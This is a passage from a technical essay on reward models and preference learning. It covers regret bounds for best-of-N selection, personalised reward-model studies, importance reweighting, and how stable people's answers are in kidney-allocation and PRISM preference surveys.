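The user loses nothing in this example, since every candidate is equally good. The inflated score does harm only if the system relies on it, for instance to decide whether the answer is good enough to act on. The system chooses worse answers when the model scores some candidates less reliably than others. Suppose one of the 40 is better than the rest by 0.15 and the model scores it exactly, while the other 39 have errors as before. At least one of the 39 scores higher than the best candidate 93% of the time, and the user then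 loses 0.15.

Rare large errors are worse. An average error of 0.04 can come entirely from one candidate in 25 being worthless but getting the maximum score. A draw of 40 then contains at least one such candidate 80% of the time, and that candidate is chosen unless another also gets the maximum score.

### When low error guarantees low regret

If the model's error is at most $\epsilon$ on every candidate, the regret is at most $2\epsilon$, by the same argument that limits the estimation error to twice the finite-class bound. A bound on the average error guarantees much less, because the error may be concentrated on one or two candidates. If a system chooses among 600 candidates that were equally common in the sample, the average error would have to be below 0.00017 to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1.

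Ackermann and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Fluri, Lang and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), which showed that a reward model with small training error can lead to a policy with large regret when the distribution shifts. For best-of-N, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out when this can happen and when it cannot. They consider a single prompt and a base policy, which is the chatbot that drafts the candidates. The reward model has mean squared error $\epsilon^2$ over the base policy's replies. They measure how well the base policy covers a better policy $\pi^*$ by

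$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right].$$

If $\pi^*$ always gives one particular reply, and the base policy gives that reply one time in 50, then $C=50$.

They first show that for any selection method, there is a problem on which its regret, compared with $\pi^*$, is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\epsilon^2}$. With a typical error of $\epsilon=0.01$, this lower bound is 0.025 for $C=100$ and 0.25 for $C=10{,}000$. Regret can therefore be high despite a small error when the base policy rarely produces good replies.

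For best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that once N is somewhat larger than $C$, the regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\epsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term covers the risk that none of the candidates is good, which falls as N grows. The second is the cost of selection. No reply can be more than N times as likely to win as it is to be drafted, so the mean squared error over winners is at most N times the mean squared error over drafts.

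The second term reflects a real danger. Suppose the base policy gives a certain worthless reply once in 1,000 drafts, and the reward model scores it at 1, above every other reply. The model scores everything else correctly, so its mean squared error is only 0.001. Best-of-N then picks the worthless reply about 1% of the time with 10 candidates, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems the regret of best-of-N grows like $\sqrt{N\epsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors, even though the base policy covers good replies well. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they observed that accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising.

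Low error guarantees low regret if $C\epsilon^2$ is small and N is neither too small nor too large. With the best choice of N, regret is of order $(C\epsilon^2)^{1/3}$, or about 0.1 for $C=10$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. Best-of-N achieves the better rate of $\sqrt{\epsilon^2}$ if $\pi^*$ makes no single reply much more likely than the base policy does. Huang and colleagues also propose a pessimistic selection method that limits how much more likely any reply can become than it was under the base policy. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{C\epsilon^2}$, or about 0.03 in the same example, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows.

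Engineers would have trouble checking these conditions for a stakeholder. To choose the best settings, they would need to know $C$ and $\epsilon$, and $C$ depends on which replies are good, which is what the reward model is meant to estimate. The theorem also uses the error on a single prompt, while a generalisation bound usually covers the average error over prompts. The error on a stakeholder's unusual request may be much larger than that average.

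### Picking the text a user would have written

Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, tested best-of-N with a separate reward model for each person. They used five writing tasks: news headlines, titles of scholarly papers, abstracts, posts on a given topic and product reviews. For each task, they chose the 20 or 30 users with the longest writing histories. A small language model saw examples of a user's earlier writing and drafted 30 candidates for each query. The target reward was ROUGE, which measures how many words a candidate shares with the text the user wrote. They trained the reward models on 80% of each user's data and tested them on the rest.

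They first measured how much a perfect reward model would gain, by letting an oracle pick the candidate with the highest ROUGE score. Its results rose quickly at first and then more slowly, in line with the formula

$$U_{\text{oracle}}(N)\approx\mu+c\,\sigma\sqrt{\ln N},$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality of the candidates, $\sigma$ is their spread, and $c$ is a constant. (They prove only that this formula with $c=\sqrt2$ is an upper limit. For the 40 scoring errors above, it gives 0.27 instead of 0.22.) On the two tasks they looked at most closely, titles and reviews, choosing among five to ten candidates was enough for the oracle to beat a language model fine-tuned on the user's own writing. No real system could use this oracle, because it needs the finished text.

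The learned reward models did much worse. A single model trained on everyone's data did no better than random choice on paper titles. Zhang and He also trained a separate model for each user, but on product reviews these did worse than the single model, even for the users they were trained for.

Their explanation starts from the correlation $\rho$ between the learned score and the true one. If average true quality rises linearly with the score, best-of-N gains $\rho$ times as much as the oracle. For example, suppose the true quality of the 40 candidates also varies, with the same standard deviation of 0.1 as the scoring errors. Then $\rho=0.71$. The winner's score is 0.31 above the average candidate's, but its true quality is only 0.15 above, compared with 0.22 for the oracle's choice.

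Zhang and He identify two causes of low correlations. In user-level collapse, a model gives nearly the same score to everything a user might want. They count a user as collapsed if the correlation is below 0.1. Collapse is more common among users whose candidates all have similar ROUGE scores, since these give the model little to learn from. In query-level reward hacking, the correlation within one query is negative, so the model tends to pick the worse candidates. With the pooled model, this happened on 46% of the queries for paper titles. The losses on these queries almost cancelled out the gains on the others, which explains why the model did no better than chance.

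They combine these failures into an effective correlation,

$$\rho_{\text{eff}}=(1-\alpha)\big[(1-\beta)\,\bar\rho_+-\beta\,|\bar\rho_-|\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of collapsed users, $\beta$ is the share of hacked queries among the remaining users, and $\bar\rho_+$ and $\bar\rho_-$ are the average correlations on the good and the hacked queries. The result can be read as the share of the oracle's gain that a reward model should achieve.

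| Task | Pooled model | Per-user model | Probabilistic per-user model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Paper titles | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Abstracts | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Topic posts | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Product reviews | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

Curves computed from these values came within a few per cent of the observed ROUGE scores in most cases. This is a fairly weak test of prediction, because Zhang and He measured the correlations on the same validation data as the scores.

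They attribute the per-user models' poor results on product reviews to collapse, which affected 25% of users under those models and none under the pooled model. Collapse can't be the whole explanation, because the per-user models had a slightly higher average correlation across users (0.43 against 0.40), and the formula they used to relate correlation to performance therefore predicts slightly better results for the per-user models. The discrepancy probably arises because this correlation is computed over all of a user's queries together. A model can raise it by telling easy queries from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose among candidates for the same query. Within queries, the average correlation was about 0.21 for the per-user models, even with collapsed users left out, and 0.46 for the pooled model.

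### The probabilistic remedy

Zhang and He's remedy is a per-user model that predicts a variance $s^2$ for each candidate as well as a score $m$. Training minimises

$$\tfrac12\ln s^2+\frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2},$$

where $y$ is the candidate's true ROUGE score. The strength with which an example pulls on the predicted score is $|y-m|/s^2$. An error of 0.2 pulls with strength 20 if the variance is 0.01, but only 5 if it is 0.04. Training can therefore raise the variance on examples the model cannot fit, and these then distort the scores less. The logarithm keeps the variance from rising everywhere. A second loss term trains the model to rank the best candidates correctly.

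On average over the five tasks, this reduced the share of collapsed users from 15% to zero and the share of hacked queries from 25% to 6%. With 30 candidates, the model closed between 51% and 84% of the gap between random choice and the oracle, depending on the task. On three of the five tasks, it needed only five to ten candidates to beat the fine-tuned language model. The paper-title task remained difficult, with 22% of queries still hacked.

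The experiments on headlines show that overall correlation, the usual measure of a reward model's quality, is a poor guide to how well the model selects answers. Adding the second loss term left the correlation at 0.92 but raised the average ROUGE score of the chosen headlines from 0.156 to 0.179. Random choice gives about 0.128, so the gain over random choice nearly doubled. The next table shows the results when Zhang and He trained on only part of each user's data.

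| Share of user's data | Correlation | Best of 5 | Best of 15 | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.130 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.134 | 0.137 | 0.136 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.138 | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| 100% | 0.92 | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.179 |

Only the model trained on all the data kept improving up to 30 candidates. With 10% of the data, choosing among five candidates gave a small gain, but most of it had disappeared by 30. Huang and colleagues' bound would suggest this pattern, since a larger error means that selection starts to do harm at a smaller N. The differences are only a few thousandths, so they may be partly noise. Still, a stakeholder who has given little feedback may be better served by a choice among fewer candidates.

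The predicted variance did not help when Zhang and He used it to make the selection itself more cautious. Subtracting twice the standard deviation from each score lowered the result for headlines from 0.179 to 0.169. They suggest that the variance is poorly calibrated for this purpose. Another reason may be that the variance measures apparent noise in the training examples, whereas a pessimistic rule requires a measure of how few examples resemble the candidate.

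The study's setting was favourable in two ways. The users had long histories, and Zhang and He say that people with little data are outside their method's scope. The reward models were also trained on candidates from the same language model that drafted the test candidates. They still helped when the drafts came from the fine-tuned language models instead, but less, which Zhang and He attribute to the change in distribution.

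### Reweighting old comparisons

Collecting new feedback on the answers a system now produces would correct for such a change, but it costs time and money. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those that resemble the new answers. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ produced the replies that people compared and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the current policy, a comparison between replies $a$ and $b$ gets the weight

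$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(b)} .$$

If the new policy gives $a$ three times as often as the old one and $b$ half as often, the weight is 1.5. The weighted loss, averaged over many old comparisons, equals the ordinary loss on comparisons of new replies.

This matters when no function in the class is right everywhere. For example, suppose the coffee drinker who prefers mid-priced coffee is modelled by rules that either always rise or always fall with price. If most of the tastings were of cheap coffee, the best-fitting rule rises with price, and a system that follows it will recommend ever more expensive coffee. The few tastings of expensive coffee then get large weights, and the refitted rule falls with price. If the class contained the true reward and the data covered every case, ordinary training would find that reward without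 weights, given enough answers.

The price is a looser bound. Let $W$ be the largest possible weight, $C_\ell$ the largest possible loss and $\mathfrak{R}_n$ the Rademacher complexity of the class. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimation error on comparisons of new replies is at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_n+W C_\ell\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} .$$

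If the policy does not change and the weights are dropped, the same bound holds with $W=1$. If the new policy makes some replies four times as likely, a pair of those replies has weight 16, and keeping the bound's second term the same takes 256 times as many comparisons. Best-of-40 can make a reply nearly 40 times as likely, so $W$ could be close to 1,600.

Reweighting cannot correct for replies that are missing from the old data. If the old policy could never produce a reply, the ratio divides by zero, and there is no comparison to reweight. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model gives every reply some positive probability, so the formal condition holds, but a reply with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly be missing from a few hundred thousand comparisons. The weights should average 1 over the old distribution, so a sample average far below 1 suggests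 that the new policy favours replies the sample lacks.

Reweighting also does not remove the chance errors on individual candidates. Among 40 equally good replies, the winner would still be the one that the refitted model overrates most. New comparisons that include recent winners would reveal this overrating.

In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, Ackermann and colleagues used the exact weights. Their system came close to the best policy after three rounds of training, while standard training stalled. For language models the exact weights would vary too much, so they raised the weights to the power 0.001. A comparison that has become a million times as likely then gets a weight of 1.014, which is close to the uncorrected weight of 1.

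The method still performed well at summarising Reddit posts. A larger reward model, standing in for human judges, scored its summaries above reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard training. But the method also changes the training penalty to keep the policy close to the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate comparison based on a single run of each variant, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding one round of reweighting raised it to 68.6%, and a second round raised it to 71.7%. The change of penalty therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement.

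### Accuracy on pairs and the quality of the chosen answer

Developers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. This can be a poor guide to how well the model selects the best answer. For example, 16 candidates form 120 pairs. A model that ranks the worst candidate first and the other 15 in the correct order gets 105 pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5%, but selects the worst answer. A model that always ranks the best candidate first and orders the rest at random selects the best answer every time, but its accuracy averages only 56%.

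*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined how well pair accuracy predicts results for personalised answers. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of points that this user wants the answer to address. For each question, a language model wrote a preferred answer that covers these points and a rejected answer that avoids them. Human raters gave both answers high marks for general quality, though the rejected answers scored somewhat lower. For coverage of the user's points, the preferred answers averaged almost 5 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

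No reward model exceeded 76% accuracy in any subject area. Most of these models saw only the question and the answers. The accuracy of one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, rose to at least 97.8% when it was given the user's list of points, so the difficulty lies in working out what a person wants.

The team then used six of the reward models in two ways. First, they used each one to pick the highest-scoring of 16 answers from a small language model. Second, they trained that language model with a standard reinforcement learning method to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Another language model rated how well the resulting answers covered each user's points, from 0 to 1. Without a reward model, the small language model's answers averaged 0.136. The accuracies in the table are averages over the benchmark's three subject areas.

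| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Best of 16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate model came first in both uses, but the least accurate came second in both. The rank correlation with accuracy, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for training. These correlations are higher than those for two earlier benchmarks. Ma and colleagues call accuracy on their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy, but six models are too few to support this claim. Two unrelated rankings of six models would correlate at 0.26 or more about a third of the time,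 and at 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Their confidence intervals are for each model's accuracy and don't address this problem.

These figures depend heavily on one model, InternLM2 1.8B. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9, so a larger study might find that accuracy predicts results fairly well. Still, there is reason to expect a gap between accuracy and results, because the benchmark's pairs contrast an answer that covers the user's points with one that deliberately avoids them, while 16 drafts by the same small model probably differ much less. The judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but this doesn't show that it can rank such similar drafts.

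The two uses also differ in how far they move from the original answers. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, and it improved on the small language model's average with all six reward models. The team trained without a penalty for departing from the original policy, so nothing limited the shift. With two of the reward models, training gave the largest improvements in the table, but with two others it left the language model worse than before. With InternLM2 20B as the reward model, the language model's score on arts and entertainment questions fell from 0.123 to 0.007.

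## Kidney allocation: when the same person answers differently

Most preference datasets record a person's answer to each comparison once, and training treats that answer as correct. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how well this assumption holds in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people the same questions repeatedly over two weeks.

The participants, members of the public recruited online, saw pairs of fictional patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. The first study described each patient by expected gain in life, child dependents, alcohol consumption and serious crimes. The second used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Each participant completed up to ten sessions of 60 pairs. Most pairs were random, but the same six appeared in every session, once each in the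 first study and twice each in the second. The team shuffled the order of the patients and features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed the 19 and 52, respectively, who gave at least 300 answers.

### Which answers changed

Boerstler and colleagues define a participant's stability on a repeated pair as the share of times they made their more common choice. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable. The measure slightly overstates consistency, because a person who tossed a coin at all twenty presentations would average 59%, not 50%.

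| Repeated pairs | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| First study, three clear pairs | 99% | 99% |
| First study, two pairs meant to be contested | 92% | 94–95% |
| First study, one contested pair | 59% | 90% |
| Second study, three clear pairs | 99% | 99% |
| Second study, three contested pairs | 53%, 63%, 72% | 86%, 86%, 88% |

People therefore went against their usual choice 10–14% of the time on contested pairs and about 1% of the time on clear ones. (The paper's abstract gives 10–18%.) In the second study, 47 of the 52 participants changed their answer to at least one repeated pair.

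People tended to change their answers more often when the decision was close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a linear Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers and computed the gap between the two patients' scores. On contested pairs, this gap had a rank correlation of 0.54 with stability. Haste does not seem to be the cause of the changes. On the most evenly contested pair, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either, since the patients in one of the clear pairs differed on all five features.

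That result is partly circular, because the fit included the repeated pairs, and someone who splits their answers to a repeated pair evenly pulls its estimated gap towards zero. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, avoided this problem by estimating each person's weights only from pairs that were not repeated. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Close decisions were again less stable. On average, participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair.

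### Models from different sessions

Boerstler and colleagues also set out to test whether the model that best fits one session is still the best fit in others. They trained a separate model on each session and measured how often two models for the same person picked the same patient, across all possible pairs of patients. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the models agreed on 80.9% of pairs in the first study and 79.6% in the second. The researchers did not count how often the best-fitting model for one session was also the best fit in others.

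Some of this disagreement is estimation error, since each model learned from at most 60 answers. To see how much, the team generated answers from an artificial decision-maker who always applied one rule. Models trained on different sessions of these answers agreed on about 88% of pairs, compared with 75.2% and 73.4% for models of different people.

The team took the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that people change their decision-making model from session to session. However, the artificial decision-maker never made a slip. A person with a fixed preference who occasionally slipped would also produce session models that agree less than 88% of the time, because each model would learn from some wrong answers. A fairer baseline would add slips at the rate observed on the repeated pairs.

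The models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, so they have less estimation error than the single-session models. The gap of about six percentage points therefore probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

### Three explanations for the same agreement

The simplest explanation for changed answers is noise around a fixed preference. Suppose each answer a participant gives flips independently with probability 0.1. Her answers to the same pair in two sessions agree if neither flips or both do, so the probability of agreement is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. A model that matched her preferences exactly would predict a single answer correctly 90% of the time, and no model could do better, because the remaining 10% is Bayes risk. The Bradley–Terry model already includes this kind of noise, but it makes flips more likely on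 pairs the participant values almost equally.

In the second study, average stability over all six repeated pairs was 93.1%, and random forests trained on individual participants predicted 89% of answers on average. If the other pairs were about as stable as the repeated ones, roughly 7 of the 11 percentage points of error would be noise that no model could remove.

Another explanation is that the preference changed. A participant might answer with perfect consistency within each session but come to think between sessions that waiting time matters more. If that changed her answers to 18% of the pairs, the two sessions would again agree 82% of the time.

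People may also form a preference only when someone asks for it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that they often do. For instance, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. Suppose that on 36% of pairs a participant picks whichever patient does better on the first feature listed, and that they answer the other 64% the same way every time. If the features are listed in random order in each session, and each patient comes out ahead half the time, two sessions will agree on all of the 64% and half of the 36%, or 82% of pairs.

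| Explanation | Agreement between two sessions | Best possible accuracy on single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer flips with probability 0.1 | 82% | 90% |
| She changes her mind about 18% of pairs | 82% | 100%, given her current preferences |
| The top feature decides 36% of pairs | 82% | 82%, or 100% if the model also has the feature order |

Agreement between two sessions therefore cannot distinguish the explanations. It also cannot determine the best possible accuracy, even if all the variation is noise. If the participant chooses at random on 36% of pairs and always answers the rest the same way, agreement is still 82%, but the best possible accuracy is 82% instead of 90%.

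### Designs that could tell them apart

Repeating a pair both within a session and in later sessions helps separate noise from changes in preference. With independent noise, two answers agree equally often whether they are ten minutes or ten days apart. If preferences change between sessions, agreement is high within a session and lower across sessions. The second study by Boerstler and colleagues and the larger follow-up both repeated pairs this way, but their stability scores pool all the answers.

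The order of the answers is informative too. Suppose a participant picks patient A in seven of ten sessions and B in the other three. Her stability is 70% whatever the order. Seven As and three Bs can be arranged in 120 orders, all equally likely if her answers are independent and she has the same chance of picking A each time. Only two of these orders switch just once, so seven As followed by three Bs would suggest that she changed her mind.

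To find preferences formed while answering, researchers can vary the wording or the order of the features, record which version each person saw, and check whether the answers change with the version. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building such variations into preference datasets. Repeating the same question could miss the problem, because the same wording may produce the same answer each time. Researchers also can't rely on people to notice errors in their recorded answers. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when their preferences had been swapped, and the label errors did not show up in the standard metrics for reward models.

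The follow-up study contains some evidence of real change. Models from different sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (rank correlation −0.12), whereas independent noise would produce no trend. Keswani and colleagues also divided participants into four groups, according to whether their answers and their session models were more or less stable than the median. For the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate on later questions. This also points to change, since noise alone would keep the error constant.

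People with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, or grown tired. In the group that was unstable on both measures, the shift in feature weights correlated with session number at 0.74. But this measure adds up squared changes from one session to the next, so it would rise even if every change were estimation error. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why people changed, and also need to collect people's reasons. The study covered only about a week, and preferences may change more over longer periods, such as the two years between surveys in PRISM-X.

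### What a bound covers when answers vary

A generalisation bound can hold under all three explanations, because it concerns only the answers people gave in the sampled sessions, not why those answers vary. If a participant changes her mind after the last session, the bound still holds for answers like her old ones but does not limit the error on her new ones.

A person's mood or tiredness may also affect all their answers in a session, in which case those answers are not independent. The number of sessions then matters for predictions about a new session, just as the number of raters did for predictions about a new person. If there are ten sessions of 60 answers, and the loss varies within and between sessions as much as it did within and between people in the earlier example, the same formula gives a bound of 0.27 for a fixed model, compared with 0.03 if all 600 answers were independent.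 A survey with a single session cannot show how much a model's error varies from day to day.

### How people reach their answers

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people in the United States about whom they would give a kidney to and why. Each participant discussed three pairs, two of which came from the earlier surveys, where many people had changed their answers.

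Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear treatments of a feature. One considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many, because the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. A linear rule has to give the second child as much weight as the first, so it will give either too little weight to the first or too much to the second. Two participants thought dependents mattered only if they, or the patient, were young. This is an interaction, like the one between poverty and waiting time in the food example.

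Another participant looked first at years of life gained and considered dependents only if the years were close. This rule can produce preferences that no reward function fits. Suppose "close" means within five years:

- Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents.
- Patient B would gain 16 years and has one dependent.
- Patient C would gain 12 years and has two dependents.

The participant picks B over A and C over B, because the years are close in both pairs and the participant chooses by dependents. But A and C are eight years apart, so the participant chooses by years and picks A over C. Even if someone gave these same three answers in every session, a Bradley–Terry model would have to treat at least one of them as noise.

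The interviews also showed people forming or revising preferences as they spoke. Four of the 20 changed their opinion about whether a feature mattered. One had dismissed working hours, but began to treat them as a sign of quality of life after seeing the second pair. Six expressed uncertainty, and some wanted more information about the patients. If people fill such gaps with different assumptions on different days, their answers will change even if their values don't. Others may waver because two of their values conflict. These accounts have limits, since an interview encourages reflection, while participants in the second survey spent an average of 8.5 seconds on each repeated pair.

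Linear models can predict people's choices well even when they misdescribe the reasoning behind them. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) refitted the data from Boerstler and colleagues' surveys with models that can learn thresholds and some interactions. These models averaged 90% accuracy in both studies, while logistic regression averaged 90% and 89%. In the new model fitted to one participant, having one dependent instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one, and life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. Logistic regression captured neither pattern but was nearly as accurate for that participant, at 76% compared with 78%.

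Average accuracy on random pairs is therefore weak evidence of which rule a person uses. The choice of rule would matter more in a hospital where nearly every patient had children, because a linear model would score patients with one child and patients with two differently, while the participant would treat them the same. The threshold models still give each patient a single score, so they cannot reproduce the cycle among A, B and C either.

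### Keeping only the stable answers

A developer might handle unstable answers by identifying the stable ones and giving them more weight. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, tried a simple version of this on kidney data from the same Duke University research group. They compared separate models for each participant, one group model for everyone, and a group model with an extra input that measures how consistently the participant answered repeated pairs. The table shows accuracy on held-out answers for three kinds of classifier. XGBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees.

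| Dataset and classifier | Individual | Group | Group with stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, XGBoost | 91.93% | 91.53% | 91.74% |
| First, random forest | 91.49% | 90.04% | 89.94% |
| First, neural network | 91.73% | 90.12% | 90.30% |
| Second, XGBoost | 89.85% | 90.88% | 90.92% |
| Second, random forest | 89.27% | 88.94% | 89.07% |
| Second, neural network | 88.82% | 86.98% | 86.32% |

Sheraz and colleagues conclude that individual models performed best on both datasets, but the group model was a percentage point better with XGBoost on the second dataset. The group models may do well partly because their inputs distinguish some participants. In the first dataset, for example, the inputs included the participant's city and time zone.

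Adding stability changed the group model's accuracy by between −0.7 and +0.2 percentage points. These differences give little support to Sheraz and colleagues, who still see potential in stable preferences. They don't refute the developer's reply either, because a person's consistency does not indicate which patient that person would choose, and the team did not give stable answers more weight in training.

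*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) goes further and discards the less stable answers. Participants compared pairs of chatbot responses, and ten of them judged some pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" answers. With so few comparisons, the 15-point difference could be due to chance, and even the strong preferences changed about a quarter of the time.

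Selecting answers by stability also changes which cases the model learns from. In the kidney studies, the stable pairs were mostly those on which nearly everyone agreed. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the difficult pairs, where answers are least stable, are also the most informative about where a person's choice switches from one patient to the other. If contested pairs make up half of the real decisions but only a tenth of the selected answers, the model's expected error on real decisions can be up to five times its error on the selected answers.

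Excluding unstable participants has similar risks. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the least consistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. In the follow-up kidney study, the people who were unstable on both measures considered more features than the others, so excluding them would remove many of the people who considered the most. A system with a separate model for each stakeholder cannot exclude an inconsistent stakeholder.

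A developer could instead ask each question three times and keep the majority answer. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being flipped, this lowers the error rate in the recorded answers from 10% to 2.8%, but participants have to answer three times as many questions. And if a participant chose A twice and then changed her mind, the developer would record A even though she no longer prefers it.

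## PRISM-X: asking people again two years later

The kidney surveys followed people for a week or two, while *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) returned to its participants after almost two years. It builds on PRISM, a public dataset of ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to chatbot answers in 2023. The study used these ratings to tune chatbots, including one that adapts to each individual, and had 530 of the same people judge the results in September 2025.

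### A few conversations per person

PRISM participants first wrote two to five sentences on how an AI system should behave. They then typed their own prompt, saw answers from up to four chatbots, and rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The highest-rated chatbot continued the conversation and gave two answers at each later turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, or about 5 conversations and 46 ratings per person.

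Researchers convert the ratings into comparisons to train reward models. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) reports about 19.5 comparisons per person. For a rule with eight weights, the scale of the estimation error, $\sqrt{d/n}$, is then 0.64, compared with 0.40 for the food-rescue participants after 50 answers.

Each person in PRISM judged answers on topics they had raised themselves. This helps if they return to the same topics, but it also means that two people seldom judged the same pair of answers, so PRISM gives little direct evidence of how much people disagree.

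### Predicting held-out answers

Accuracy figures from different papers on PRISM are not comparable because the papers select users and build test pairs differently. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison on the same data in *One Adapts to Any*. They kept 1,287 users, trained on half of each person's data, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over 20 random divisions of the users. Most of the models score answers from the same embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an existing reward model computes from a prompt and an answer.

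| Model | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| Existing reward model, not trained on PRISM | 59.5% |
| One Bradley–Terry model for everyone | 64.4% |
| PAL: each person is a mixture of prototypes | 61.5% |
| LoRe: each person weights shared features | 63.0% |
| VPL: a learned code for each person | 64.3% |
| Meta reward modelling, same embeddings | 64.9% |
| Meta reward modelling, newer embeddings | 65.3% |

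Cai and colleagues' own method, meta reward modelling, scores an answer with a weighted sum of two base functions, using separate weights for each person. Training aims to find starting weights that can be adapted well to a person using a few answers. For each user, the algorithm fits the weights to a tenth of the training answers and measures the loss on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the base functions to reduce that loss, with more emphasis on users whose loss remains high.

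Most of the improvement comes from training on PRISM, even without personalisation. The pooled model is 4.9 percentage points more accurate than the existing reward model, and the best personalised method with the same embeddings adds another half a point. PAL and LoRe do worse than the pooled model. Without the emphasis on hard-to-predict users, meta reward modelling scored 64.5%, almost the same as the pooled model.

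Cai and colleagues also report accuracy for the users whom each method predicts worst. With their own method, the bottom tenth of users averaged 37.9%, the bottom fifth 43.4% and the bottom half 52.8%. They attribute the low figures to unusual preferences that are hard to learn, but chance could produce them too. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user and each user had ten test pairs, about half of the 19.5 that Yu and colleagues count, chance alone would give averages of 37%, 44% and 53%. With 15 test pairs each, the bottom tenth would average 43%. For one person with ten test pairs, the generalisation bound for a fixed model is 0.43, so we cannot tell from these data which people a model works badly for.

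### Separating the personal part from the shared part

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measure directly what the personal part of a model contributes. They give person $u$ the reward

$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w+\delta_u),$$

where $e(x,y)$ is the embedding, $V$ is a set of shared features, $\bar w$ holds weights common to everyone and $\delta_u$ is that person's deviation from them. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves a single model for the whole population. On PRISM, with 1,029 users and a median of 15 held-out pairs each, this shared model predicted 63.3% of answers, compared with 59.0% for the existing reward model. A direction fitted to a user predicted that user's answers no better than a direction fitted to another, randomly chosen user.

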